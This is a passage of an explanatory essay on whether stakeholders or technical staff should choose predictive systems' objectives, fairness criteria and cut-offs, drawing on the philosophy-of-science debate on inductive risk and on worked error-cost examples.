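# Who should choose the objectives, fairness criteria and resource thresholds of predictive systems: stakeholders or technical staff?

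## The claim and the parts of a predictive system it concerns

A predictive system uses records of past cases to estimate how likely some outcome is in a new one. Public agencies, hospitals and companies rely on these estimates when they decide whom to help, treat, inspect, hire or detain. Most recent systems use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from the records instead of following rules that a person wrote. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, worked on with researchers. It ranks tenants facing eviction by their risk of homelessness so that rent money can go to the 100 people at the top of the list. *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the state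 prosecutor's office in Zacatecas, Mexico, a weekly list of 300 open cases likely to close within six months.

Somebody has to decide what a predictive system predicts, which of its mistakes matter most, what counts as fair treatment of different groups, and how many people receive help or scrutiny. These decisions easily end up with the technical staff, meaning the data scientists, statisticians and engineers who build and test the system, because every setting in the software must have a value. If nobody else chooses that value, the technical staff do, either by setting it themselves or by leaving the default in place.

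People disagree about who should choose a predictive system's objectives, fairness criteria and resource thresholds. Some think these choices are political and belong to stakeholders, meaning anyone with a claim to a say in the system: the body that commissioned it, the front-line workers who use it, the people it affects, or the wider public. Others think the choices need expertise, or that wide participation is the wrong remedy for bad choices.

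### The claim, in 2026 and in 2017

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue that stakeholders, "not technicians", should choose a predictive system's objective function, fairness criteria and resource threshold, because these choices are political. Both are data scientists at Tecnológico de Monterrey, and one has long experience of building such systems for governments. An objective function is the quantity that a system's builders set it to maximise or minimise. A fairness criterion is a formal condition on how the system's decisions or errors may differ between groups. A resource threshold is the point on a ranked list at which the organisation stops because it has run out of staff or money.

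De Unánue and Sobrino reach this conclusion by asking what makes a model good. A model in use changes the thing it predicts. Prosecutors who receive a ranked list, for example, interview different witnesses and analyse different evidence, and the results become the data for the next model. De Unánue and Sobrino therefore judge a model by its effects, compared with what the organisation did before. Whether those effects are good depends on what somebody wanted, and whose wants count is a political question. Under the twelfth of their thirteen theses, the data scientist sets out the options and the consequences of each, and the stakeholder chooses, then chooses again whenever the model has changed its surroundings enough. Besides the three items above, the thesis gives stakeholders the choice of models and actions. It applies to institutions that use predictions to decide about people. De Unánue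 and Sobrino exempt scientific uses such as predicting the structure of proteins, where the prediction has no effect on the protein.

The idea is older than their paper. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) studied the scores that courts and parole boards use to judge whether someone will reoffend. They defined several kinds of fairness, showed that some of them conflict with one another and with accuracy, and concluded that settling the trade-offs would fall to stakeholders, "not criminologists, not statisticians and not computer scientists". They asked how many unforeseen crimes a given improvement in fairness is worth, and called this a matter of values, law and politics. Their conclusion is a notable concession because they work in the disciplines they were ruling out, but that doesn't show it is right.

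Berk was more specific about procedure in *Accuracy and Fairness for Juvenile Justice Risks Assessments* (2017), arguing that the balancing should go through legal and legislative channels, as it always has. Stephanie Wykstra took up the same conclusion in *What is “Fair”?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) but wanted more people involved. Wykstra asked whether the communities that a risk tool affects, and not only policy-makers, would be able to weigh in on the kind of fairness it prioritizes, the sort of risk it measures and the level of risk at which a defendant is released.

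### From a target variable to an action

To see where these choices sit, it helps to follow one system from start to finish. Suppose that a city housing office knows of 1,000 tenants who are behind on rent. If nobody steps in, 200 of them will lose their homes. The office has advisers who can negotiate with landlords and sort out benefit claims, but they can see only 100 tenants. The office commissions a model to help pick the 100. (The office and its numbers are invented.)

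The work begins with a **target variable**, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. To predict who will lose their home, the office has to find something in its files that stands for that loss, such as a court order for possession within six months, and every possible measure leaves somebody out. In Allegheny County the target was any use of homelessness services in the next 12 months. Vajiac and colleagues point out that this misses people who sleep on a friend's sofa or in a car. In Zacatecas the target was a case being finalised within six months, and a case can count as finalised because it moved to another unit or because nothing more could be done with it. Ranking cases by the seriousness of the offence would presumably produce quite a different list.

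Technical staff take part in this first choice. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) is based on interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how their teams had picked a target variable and how they knew it was the right one. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) summarises an ethnography of data-science work by Passi and Barocas, which found that turning an organisation's goals into a technical target takes judgement and negotiation.

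The next step is **training**, in which the program adjusts the model until its predictions fit past cases as closely as possible. A loss function (an objective function that the program minimizes) defines what counts as a close fit. The technical staff usually train many models and keep the one that does best on some further measure. The Allegheny team trained over 5,000 variants and compared them by how many people in the top 100 later used homelessness services.

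That measure affected which tenants were on the list, even though it sounds neutral. About half of the tenants who became homeless had never been homeless before. One of the team's best models identified 55% of the people who became homeless again, but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time. In a group of tenants from September 2021 that the team examined, over 80% of those who received rent money under the county's existing system had no history of homelessness. Switching to the new ranking could therefore move help from tenants who had never been homeless to those who had, and the team was looking for ways to predict first-time homelessness better.

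The trained model gives each new case a **score**, usually an estimate of risk between 0% and 100%. This can be compared with the **base rate**, the share of a group in which the outcome occurs, which is 20% for the 1,000 tenants and was about 2% for the people facing eviction in Allegheny County. Scores have **calibration** if the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of the cases given a 30% risk turn out positive. Technical staff can check calibration against past records, and hardly anyone proposes that stakeholders vote on it.

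A risk score leads to action only once someone sets a **cut-off**, which can produce two kinds of error. A **false positive** is a case that the system flags but should not have, here a tenant who gets an appointment but would have kept the home anyway. A **false negative** is a case that it should have flagged but missed. The cut-off can be based on the harm of each error or on capacity. The first method uses the error-cost ratio, the number of false positives that someone judges to be as bad as one false negative. This ratio yields a cost-based cut-off, the risk score above which acting is worthwhile. The second method uses capacity, written *k*, which is the number of cases the organisation can act on. The office goes down the list until it has reached *k* names.

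Precision at *k* is the share of the top *k* cases that are true cases, and recall at *k* is the share of all true cases that are in the top *k*. The housing office's results on these two measures are as follows.

| Tenants seen (*k*) | True cases among them | False positives | False negatives | Precision at *k* | Recall at *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 160 | 80% | 20% |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 130 | 70% | 35% |
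| 200 | 110 | 90 | 90 | 55% | 55% |
| 400 | 160 | 240 | 40 | 40% | 80% |

With its present staff, the office is in the second row. Its advisers see 70 tenants who would otherwise lose their homes and miss 130. Drawing 100 names at random would find about 20. The rows can also be used to check calibration: tenants ranked 101st to 200th include 40 true cases (110 less 70), so a calibrated model gives them an average risk of 40%. Going further down the list finds more true cases but wastes more appointments, and the table does not show the best place to stop. De Unánue and Sobrino regard precision and recall at *k* as the measures that matter, because resources are always finite, and they call the choice of *k* a political and institutional decision.

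What counts as an error depends on the target variable. In Allegheny County, about 20 of the 100 highest-ranked tenants used homelessness services within a year, ten times the base rate. The other 80 or so were false positives. The team followed one list, from May 2019, for longer and found that 25 of its 100 tenants became homeless within one year and 32 within four. Under a four-year target, seven of the one-year false positives would have been correct predictions, with no change to the model.

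The last step is the **action**. The housing office offers advice to people on its list, and a false positive takes an hour of an adviser's time. A similar score in a courtroom can keep someone in jail. In Zacatecas, one set of scores is used for two actions. Prosecutors see the 300 cases most likely to close, and the system also lists roughly 1,000 of the least likely so that the office can review whether the legal time limit has run out on them. A high risk does not mean that the action will work. An adviser may be least able to help the tenant who is most certain to lose a home. Vajiac and colleagues could not tell from past records what would have happened to the same people with and without rent money, so they planned a randomised trial to find out.

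Fairness criteria can enter this sequence at several points. Berk and colleagues sort corrections by whether they alter the data before training, the training itself or the model's output afterwards. The Allegheny team assessed fairness by comparing recall between groups. Black residents were 60% of the people who became homeless but are 14% of the county's population, so the team wanted recall to be higher for Black tenants than for white ones. The ratios of Black to white recall in its two best models were 1.34 and 1.14. The ratios of women's recall to men's were 0.90 and 0.87, which the team described as slightly under-serving women and left for further consideration. Someone who defined fairness as equal recall would have asked for a ratio of exactly one in both comparisons.

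### The argument in four premises

Neither De Unánue and Sobrino nor Berk and colleagues set their reasoning out as a chain of premises, but this one fits both papers:

1. Data and technique do not settle what a system should optimise, how it should trade one kind of error against the other, which fairness criterion it should meet, or how many people it should reach.
2. Value judgements settle these things, that is, judgements about what is good, fair or worth a cost, and they create winners and losers.
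3. Such judgements should be made by those with a legitimate claim to make them.
4. Stakeholders have that claim, and technical staff as such do not.

If all four hold, the choices belong to stakeholders. The economist Maximilian Kasy makes a similar argument about AI in general in *The Political Economy of AI* (2024). He starts from the premise that AI systems maximise a single measurable objective. People have different objectives, so such systems produce winners and losers, and any judgement for society as a whole has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Kasy concludes that AI needs democratic control.

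The first premise has the widest support, including among people who build these systems, but they dispute how much it covers. De Unánue and Sobrino themselves cite work on public-policy projects in which making a model fairer barely reduced its accuracy, and there is less to decide when nobody has to give anything up. Philosophers of science disagree about the second premise in their debate over inductive risk, the risk that accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence is a mistake with harmful consequences.

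One can accept both premises without reaching the conclusion. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote guidance for American national-security agencies that grew out of a federal commission on AI. They agree that setting a threshold or weighting several objectives involves value judgements, and they want agencies to document them. They say that some person or organisation has to decide, but not who it should be. In their medical example, "an engineer or policy maker" moves the threshold, which suggests that they would accept either.

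Premises 3 and 4 are about authority, and they draw the most resistance. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, wants everyone affected by an algorithm's decisions to have a say in its objective, in companies as well as governments. Autor (2026), in a largely admiring review of Kasy's book on the subject, expects many readers to be uncomfortable with these prescriptions and raises two objections they might make. One is that firms already answer to customers, who can refuse to buy, and that nobody asks for democratic control of products such as breakfast cereal. The other is that AI may be too complex for citizens to deliberate about. Kasy replies to this second objection that the public can debate the objective even where the algorithm is hard to follow.

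The fourth premise contains two claims that need separate support. The positive claim depends on who the stakeholders are, since a city council, a housing adviser and a tenant in arrears may want different things from the same list. The words "as such" limit the negative claim. Under the premise, a data scientist who lives in the city has the same say as any other resident, but skill in building the model gives them no further right to decide whom it should serve.

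## Whether design choices are value judgements

The second premise holds that value judgements settle what a system optimises, how it trades one error against another and whom it reaches. Technical staff can reply that they only estimate risks and that somebody else decides what to do about them. Philosophers of science have debated since the mid-twentieth century whether anyone can fully separate these two jobs. The debate was mostly about laboratory science, but in recent years several philosophers of science have applied its arguments to machine learning.

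### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot do their work without judging how bad a mistake would be. ("Qua" means "in the role of".) Rudner began by setting aside some easier arguments for a similar conclusion, such as that scientists choose which problems to study and that they have likes and dislikes like anyone else. An opponent can grant all this and reply that such values stay outside the reasoning itself. Rudner wanted to find a value judgement inside it, and reasoned as follows:

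1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Two examples support the fourth step. We want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient before we accept that it doesn't, because a mistake could kill, but we need much less certainty to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that probability high enough.

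Statisticians face the same decision when they choose a significance level. Researchers who test at the 5% level accept a one-in-twenty chance of reporting an effect when none exists. Rudner quoted an admission in a textbook of the time that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

The housing office is in a similar position. Suppose a tenant has a 30% risk of losing their home. Putting the tenant on the list is a bit like accepting the hypothesis that they will lose it. The office can't learn from more records of past tenants whether 30% is high enough to justify that, because the answer depends on how the harm of a lost home compares with that of a wasted appointment.

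### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, disputed the first step. Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would take a value judgement, but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. On this view, scientists should work out how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence and let the people who will act on it decide whether that is probable enough.

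Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Testers examine a sample, find no active virus and estimate the probability that the whole batch is safe. Jeffrey argues that nobody can say whether that probability is high enough to accept the batch until they know what the vaccine is for. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs to be surer than a veterinarian about to inoculate a pet monkey. Passing or failing the batch may therefore serve one of them badly, but if the testers report the probability, each can weigh it against the harm a mistake would do.

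The weighing is simple arithmetic. Jeffrey imagines a skater who thinks it four times as likely that the ice on a lake will hold as that it will break. If skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the skater can count them as +1 and −1, multiply by the odds and get 4 − 1 = 3, which is positive, so the skater should try the ice. If the water is dangerously cold and falling in would be five times as bad as skating is good, the sum becomes 4 − 5 = −1, and the skater should stay on the bank, even though the ice is just as likely to hold. One person could supply the odds and another the values, and technical staff have this division of labour in mind when they say they only estimate risks.

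Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.9, which could also be wrong. According to the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), some of Jeffrey's defenders answer that being 90% confident is a state of mind and involves no act of acceptance. Their critics respond that real scientists' confidence does not simply follow from the evidence, as an ideal reasoner's would, so they end up doing something very like accepting a hypothesis. The critics seem right, at least about published figures. A team that prints 0.9 in a report has decided to stop checking, and it would presumably have checked for longer if more had been at stake. Jeffrey claimed only that his position is the one we reach if we give up Rudner's first step, not that it is fully satisfactory.

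### Choices that the user never sees

Heather Douglas revived and broadened the argument in her 2000 paper *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Carl Hempel, who coined the term "inductive risk" in the 1960s, had applied it only to accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists run the same kind of risk earlier, when they choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret their results.

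Her examples come from studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Researchers give a dioxin to laboratory animals and compare their cancer rate with that of untreated animals, some of which get cancer anyway. The significance level determines how large the difference must be before it counts as an effect. A stricter level produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. To reduce both, researchers need a better experiment, such as one with more animals. A false positive could lead to needless regulation of industry, and a false negative could leave the public exposed to a carcinogen.

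This is a problem for Jeffrey's view because officials who receive the result cannot correct for a choice they don't know about. Douglas calls such choices "risks never brought to the light of public decision-making". She adds that people treat what scientists say as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility if a foreseeable error does harm.

Douglas argues that values should not replace evidence. Wishing that dioxins were harmless, for example, is no reason to believe that they are. But values can affect how much evidence to ask for, which she calls their indirect role. They have a direct role in deciding whether to take an action, as when researchers refuse to experiment on people without their consent.

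Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, split the argument into two claims and reject both. The first is that science's own standards cannot determine how much evidence is enough. They reply that a significance test only establishes whether the data show a real difference, and that scientists accept a theory after many kinds of evidence have ruled out the alternatives. The possibility of error therefore does not prove that social values must fill a gap. The second claim is that social values may legitimately fill it. They reply that people have no agreed way to settle disputes about such values, so bringing them in would invite wishful thinking and weaken the conclusions. On the other side, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede to a different critic that some versions of the argument fail, but hold that research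 involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

Even if the critics are right about science, their case is harder to make for a predictive system. Uygun Tunç and Tunç distinguish between accepting a scientific claim and making a practical decision, and much of their defence depends on scientists having time to reach agreement, whereas the housing office has to fill its appointments this week. Their position also gives technical staff no special right to decide how much weight to give the loss of a home. If anything, it suggests that technical staff should keep such judgements out of the estimate and leave them to the people who decide how to act on it.

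### Error costs inside a classifier

It may not be possible to keep value judgements out of design choices. In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) examines classifiers, which sort cases into two groups, and argues that the consequences of errors affect how these models turn out.

Karaca's example is a bank that wants a model to approve or refuse loans. The model multiplies each fact about an applicant, such as income or savings, by a weight, adds up the results and approves the loan if the total is above a threshold. During training, the program adjusts the weights and the threshold to minimise the total cost of the model's mistakes on past applicants. Calculating that total requires a cost for each kind of mistake. A bank that is keen to grow will treat turning away a good customer as worse than lending to a bad one, while a cautious bank will treat lending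 to a bad customer as worse. The two banks can therefore get different models from the same records.

Counting all errors as equal is also a value judgement, and a strange one, because it treats a wasted appointment and a lost home as equally bad. It means the model is trained to maximise accuracy, the share of cases it predicts correctly, which can be a poor goal when the outcome is rare. A model that predicted that no tenant would lose their home would be correct for 800 of the housing office's 1,000 tenants, but it would identify none of the 200 who would lose theirs.

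Karaca concludes that modellers have to make social value judgements while they build a classifier, and that this conflicts with Jeffrey's advice. If the finished model only approves or refuses, it is too late to report probabilities. The housing office could not tell whether a tenant the model passed over had a 3% or a 30% risk, so it could not apply its own view of how bad each kind of error would be.

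### A calibrated score with a cut-off that the user picks

Many systems produce a score instead of a verdict. Karaca notes that classifiers can be probabilistic, but the worked example uses one that gives a verdict. Does Karaca's argument still hold if the technical staff deliver a calibrated risk score and the user chooses the cut-off?

For the error-cost ratio, it need not. A program can learn probabilities without knowing what anyone thinks of the errors. One common way is to minimise squared error. If the model gives a tenant a probability *p* of losing their home, the loss is (1 − *p*)² if they do lose it and *p*² if they don't. Suppose that the true chance for tenants of this kind is *q*. The average loss is then

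*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the model, so the loss is smallest when *p* equals *q*. With a true chance of 30%, a score of 30% has an average loss of 0.21 and a score of 50% has 0.25. Minimising this loss doesn't require anyone to decide how many wasted appointments are as bad as a lost home. Users make that judgement later, when they set a cut-off, and like Jeffrey's veterinarian and doctor, they can choose differently. An advice service might contact everyone above 10%, while a charity that pays off whole debts might start at 50%.

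Karaca's argument applies to classifiers with the costs built in. Jeffrey's division of labour still holds for the error-cost ratio when users get a good score from the model and set the cut-off themselves. Karaca accepts part of this, holding that measuring how well a model fits the test data involves no social values, but deciding whether the fit is good enough for a given use does.

Even if stakeholders choose the cut-off, technical staff still make choices that affect who is judged to be at risk, because many different models can be well calibrated. If the overall rate were 20%, a model that gave every tenant a risk of 20% would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Two equally well-calibrated models can also give the same tenant different risks, for example if one uses only whether the tenant was behind on rent in an earlier year and the other uses only whether the tenant has recently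 lost a job.

| Earlier arrears | Lost a job | Tenants | Lose their home | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 250 | 90 | 28% | 28% |
| Yes | No | 250 | 50 | 28% | 12% |
| No | Yes | 250 | 50 | 12% | 28% |
| No | No | 250 | 10 | 12% | 12% |

Both models are calibrated. Each gives 500 tenants a 28% risk, and 140 of those 500 lose their homes. The two also have the same squared error. But with a cut-off of 20%, A flags the 250 tenants in the second row and misses those in the third, and B does the opposite. An official who only moved the cut-off would never discover this difference.

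Using both facts is a good technical answer in this example. The combined model gives the four groups 36%, 20%, 20% and 4%, and is more accurate than either A or B. Accuracy can settle many such disputes, but it can't determine which records are worth the expense and intrusion of collecting them, or which model to choose when several are equally accurate. The Allegheny County team had to choose between top models that differed in how well they found Black and white tenants.

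The choice of loss function can matter too. Squared error and logarithmic loss are both common and both favour true probabilities, but logarithmic loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. If a tenant loses their home, a predicted risk of 1% instead of 10% raises the squared error by about a fifth and doubles the logarithmic loss. When a model is too simple to fit everyone well, the two losses can lead to different scores for the same person.

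Choosing a different cut-off cannot change the target variable either. A model trained on court orders still estimates the risk of a court order.

In practice, users may not choose the cut-off at all. Johnson discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that gives American judges a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its defenders could argue as Jeffrey did, pointing out that the company's guide for practitioners describes five steps in handling a case, with the score used only in the first, and that a judge could use the score either to refuse bail or to decide who gets help in staying out of trouble. Johnson is unconvinced, citing analyses in which such scores swayed judges' rulings, often widening sentencing gaps for marginalised groups. Johnson adds that most machine-learning programs do more than estimate a probability, because organisations use them to sort and label people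 automatically. Even a score can contain cut-offs that the user did not choose, since a vendor who shows it as "low", "medium" or "high" has set two.

### Whether values run through the whole algorithm

Going beyond error costs, Johnson claims that no learning algorithm of practical use could be value-free, even if a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests had designed it.

The argument starts from the fact that any set of records fits many rules. The tenants who lost their homes last year may all have had low incomes, but they may also have shared a landlord or been born in spring. To pick one pattern and apply it to new cases, a program needs assumptions that the data do not supply. Defenders of value-free science reply that scientists can choose these assumptions using only epistemic values, meaning those that help us find the truth, such as accuracy, simplicity and agreement with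 what we already know.

Johnson answers with two arguments, adapted from the philosopher Helen Longino, that we cannot separate epistemic values from social ones. The first is that anyone who prefers simplicity to a rival virtue, such as novelty, must justify the preference, and the justification will eventually appeal to social aims. The second is that a seemingly neutral virtue takes on the values of the society in which people apply it. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 at the same dose for men and women. Some twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and that many were unfit to drive the next morning. It was simple to assume that everyone metabolised the drug in the same way, but the assumption treated men's metabolism as the standard.

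Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025), finds this reasoning too quick. Data alone never settle a conclusion, but a factual belief, rather than a value judgement, can fill the gap. For example, someone who sees one sample of a salt form a certain crystal may conclude that every sample will, because they believe, though the sample alone doesn't show it, that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form.

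Sterkenburg also defends simplicity, using a theorem from machine learning theory. The theorem concerns a program that picks, from a fixed set of candidate models, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on its training data. If the set is limited enough, the data are plentiful and new cases come from the same source as the old ones, the program will probably pick a model almost as good as the best in the set. The guarantee disappears if the set is not limited enough. Simplicity is therefore a condition for accuracy here, and a designer can want it for that reason alone. Other theorems show that no single set of candidates suits every problem, so designers still have to make assumptions, but they can base them on what they know about the subject.

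Ambien is a fairly good example of this. A researcher who cared only about the truth would have had good reason to test the drug separately on women, since the assumption that women and men metabolize it the same way was false. Values may well explain why nobody checked. That is a good reason to ask who decides what to check, but it does not make simplicity itself political.

In a real system, however, Sterkenburg finds choices that the evidence does not determine. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They built in the assumption that a detector useful in one part of an image would be useful elsewhere, which is a factual belief about shapes. But they minimised squared error because their training method could not work with a plain count of mistakes, and they chose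 the network's starting values partly for convenience. Someone also had to judge that Buffalo's handwriting was representative enough, and the network did fail on styles missing from the training data. Sterkenburg concludes that non-epistemic judgements are inevitable in practice, though there are good epistemic reasons too. Sterkenburg describes the argument from inductive risk as generally regarded as the strongest of its kind, but does not assess it in the paper.

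Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as ethical and social values. The answer makes a large difference to who should choose. If "value-laden" covers a network's initial parameter values, then almost everything in a system is value-laden, and the second premise no longer helps identify the choices that a city council or a tenant would want to make.

Sterkenburg's paper also suggests a way to narrow the premise. It treats the loss function and the fairness criterion as part of stating the problem, because they specify what counts as success before anyone works out how to learn from the data. It concedes that the boundary blurs in real systems. The choices that De Unánue and Sobrino want to give to stakeholders are mostly of this kind. A city that pays for 200 appointments instead of 100 has decided how to spend its money, which depends directly on values,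 rather than drawn a conclusion from uncertain evidence. Critics of the inductive-risk argument can therefore accept the second premise for objectives, fairness criteria and resource thresholds, which makes it easier to defend for these choices than the long dispute over Rudner might suggest. The dispute matters more for choices that look purely technical, such as which data to trust and when to stop testing.

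### The range of choices in one system

Justin Biddle's study of recidivism prediction shows how many choices of both sorts a single system can involve. (Recidivism is reoffending, and COMPAS is Biddle's main case.) As Sterkenburg summarises it, Biddle finds that developers take risks that reflect values at six stages or more:

- **Framing the problem.** A court could ask who is likely to be arrested again, or who would benefit from support.
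- **Data and the model's abilities.** Police records show arrests, and these depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.
- **Accuracy and explainability.** A model that a defendant's lawyer can follow may predict slightly worse than one that nobody can.
- **Fairness.** Developers can compare error rates between groups, or compare what a given score means in each group.
- **Outputs.** The program can show a percentage or a coloured band, and can report one risk or several.
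- **Transparency in use.** Somebody decides whether defendants may see how the program arrived at the score.

(The stages are Biddle's, and the examples are added here.) Only the choice of outputs has much to do with cut-offs. A judge who received a perfectly calibrated percentage and chose the cut-off carefully would still rely on other people's decisions at the other stages.

Some of these stages also contain factual questions that technical staff are well placed to answer. They can measure how much less accurate an explainable model is. If it is just as accurate, there is no value judgement to make. If it is two percentage points less accurate, somebody has to decide whether a defendant's ability to contest the score justifies that loss, which further measurement can't settle.

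### From a value judgement to the right to make it

That design choices are value judgements does not yet show that stakeholders are entitled to make them. The arguments about inductive risk do not justify this step from the second premise to the third, and the people who made those arguments disagree about who should make such judgements.

Rudner left the value judgements to scientists, who were already making them, but wanted them to do so consciously, eventually with the help of a "science of ethics". Jeffrey gave the judgement to whoever acts on the probability, such as the doctor or the veterinarian, and did not discuss whether the child's parents should have a say. Douglas holds scientists responsible for the errors they can foresee, partly because only they can see some of the choices. Karaca expects the modeller to set the error costs according to the values of the model's intended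 users. In the loan example, the intended user is the bank, so the applicants' values are not considered. Johnson, who finds values almost everywhere, asks for more involvement by experts in moral philosophy, critical theory and gender studies, and for oversight bodies like the review boards that vet medical research.

Each of these positions is compatible with the second premise. People routinely leave value judgements to someone in a particular role. For example, a triage nurse decides which patient can wait, and few people would conclude that the patients should vote on it. People might want the hospital to publish its rules, or an elected body to approve them, but the reasons for those demands are accountability and consent.

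The argument therefore still needs a principle about who has the authority to choose, and several are available. One is that people harmed by an error should have a say in how heavily it counts, which would favour the tenants in arrears. Another is that whoever spends public money must answer to voters, which would favour the city council. A third is that hard moral questions should go to those who have studied them, in which case the choice might belong to neither the tenants nor the council.

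## Objective functions and the cost of errors

Who should choose a system's objective may depend on which of three choices "objective" refers to. The first is the target variable, such as a court order within six months. The second is the loss function that the program minimises in training, such as squared error. The third is a set of weights that combines several aims into one number, for example by counting a lost home as equal to four wasted appointments. The housing office could change any one of these without changing the others. A city council might well have views on the target and the weights, but it is unlikely to have any on the loss function.

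### From error costs to a cut-off

The simplest weights are the costs of the two kinds of error. Suppose that a tenant has a probability *p* of losing their home. Write C(FN) for the harm of a false negative (missing a tenant who needed help) and C(FP) for the harm of a false positive (a wasted appointment). If the office passes the tenant over, the expected harm is *p* × C(FN). If it offers an appointment, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × C(FP). It should therefore act when

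*p* × C(FN) > (1 − *p*) × C(FP).

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the cost-based cut-off:

*t* = C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN)).

The cut-off depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a wasted appointment. If it is *r* times as bad, the cut-off is 1/(1 + *r*). *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent result for calibrated scores. This formula works only if the scores are calibrated. If half of the tenants with a score of 30% went on to lose their homes, a cut-off of one third would wrongly leave them out.

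The housing office's ranked list of 1,000 tenants shows how much the ratio matters. The table below divides the list into bands and assigns each tenant a risk equal to the share of true cases in their band.

| Tenants ranked | True cases | Risk | Equal costs (*t* = 50%) | 2:1 (*t* = 33%) | 4:1 (*t* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | See | See | See |
| 51–100 | 30 of 50 | 60% | See | See | See |
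| 101–200 | 40 of 100 | 40% | Pass over | See | See |
| 201–400 | 50 of 200 | 25% | Pass over | Pass over | See |
| 401–1,000 | 40 of 600 | 7% | Pass over | Pass over | Pass over |
| **Tenants seen** | | | **100** | **200** | **400** |

Adding up the harm directly gives the same answer. Seeing 200 tenants wastes 90 appointments and misses 90 true cases. At 2:1, where a missed case counts twice as much as a wasted appointment, the total harm is 90 + 2 × 90 = 270, compared with 290 for seeing 100 tenants and 320 for seeing 400.

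The model and the records are the same in all three columns, yet the list grows from 100 names to 400. Nothing in the records determines which ratio is right. On the other hand, a rough ratio may be enough. Going from 200 tenants to 400 finds 50 more true cases and wastes 150 more appointments, so it is worthwhile at any ratio above 3:1. Seeing the last 600 tenants is worthwhile only above 14:1. Someone who thinks a missed case is five times as bad as a wasted appointment and someone who thinks it is ten times as bad would therefore choose the same 400 people. (With finer scores than these five bands, their lists would differ somewhat.)

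Technical staff need to be careful about how they ask for the error-cost ratio. An appointment takes an hour of an adviser's time whether or not the tenant needed it. If the official judges a lost home to be five times as bad as the loss of that hour, then a false negative is only four times as bad as a false positive, because missing the tenant saves the hour. The correct cut-off is 20%, but a programmer who entered five as the ratio would get 17%.

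The derivation also holds only if advice always prevents the harm. If advice saved only half of the homes at risk, the expected benefit of each appointment would halve and the cut-off would double to 40%. A trial like the one planned in Allegheny County could measure how often advice works.

Many classifiers flag a case when its score is above 0.5. Putting *t* = 0.5 into the formula gives C(FP) = C(FN), so a team that keeps this default has assumed that missing a tenant is no worse than wasting an appointment. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) gives naive Bayes and decision trees as examples of common classifiers with this default. The paper also compares two models over the whole range of relative error costs. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the average losses were 0.510 for model A and 0.375 for model B. Setting the cut-off from the costs reduced them to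 0.328 and 0.231. A third rule, which used the costs to set the share of cases flagged, gave 0.188 and 0.248. Model A did better under this rule because it ranked cases well, although its probabilities were poor. A buyer therefore needs to know how users will set the cut-off before choosing between the models.

Judging a model by its accuracy also assumes that all errors are equally bad, yet the practice is common. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at two of the conferences, one of them devoted to fairness and accountability.

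### Health spending as a measure of need

A well-chosen cut-off is of limited use if the model predicts the wrong thing. The leading historical case comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial program that picked patients for "high-risk care management", which gives patients extra help from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to roughly 200 million Americans a year.

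Outside researchers can rarely see how such a program works, but this team had its inputs, scores and target variable. They also had the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for a decision. The program did not use race. Its target was each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

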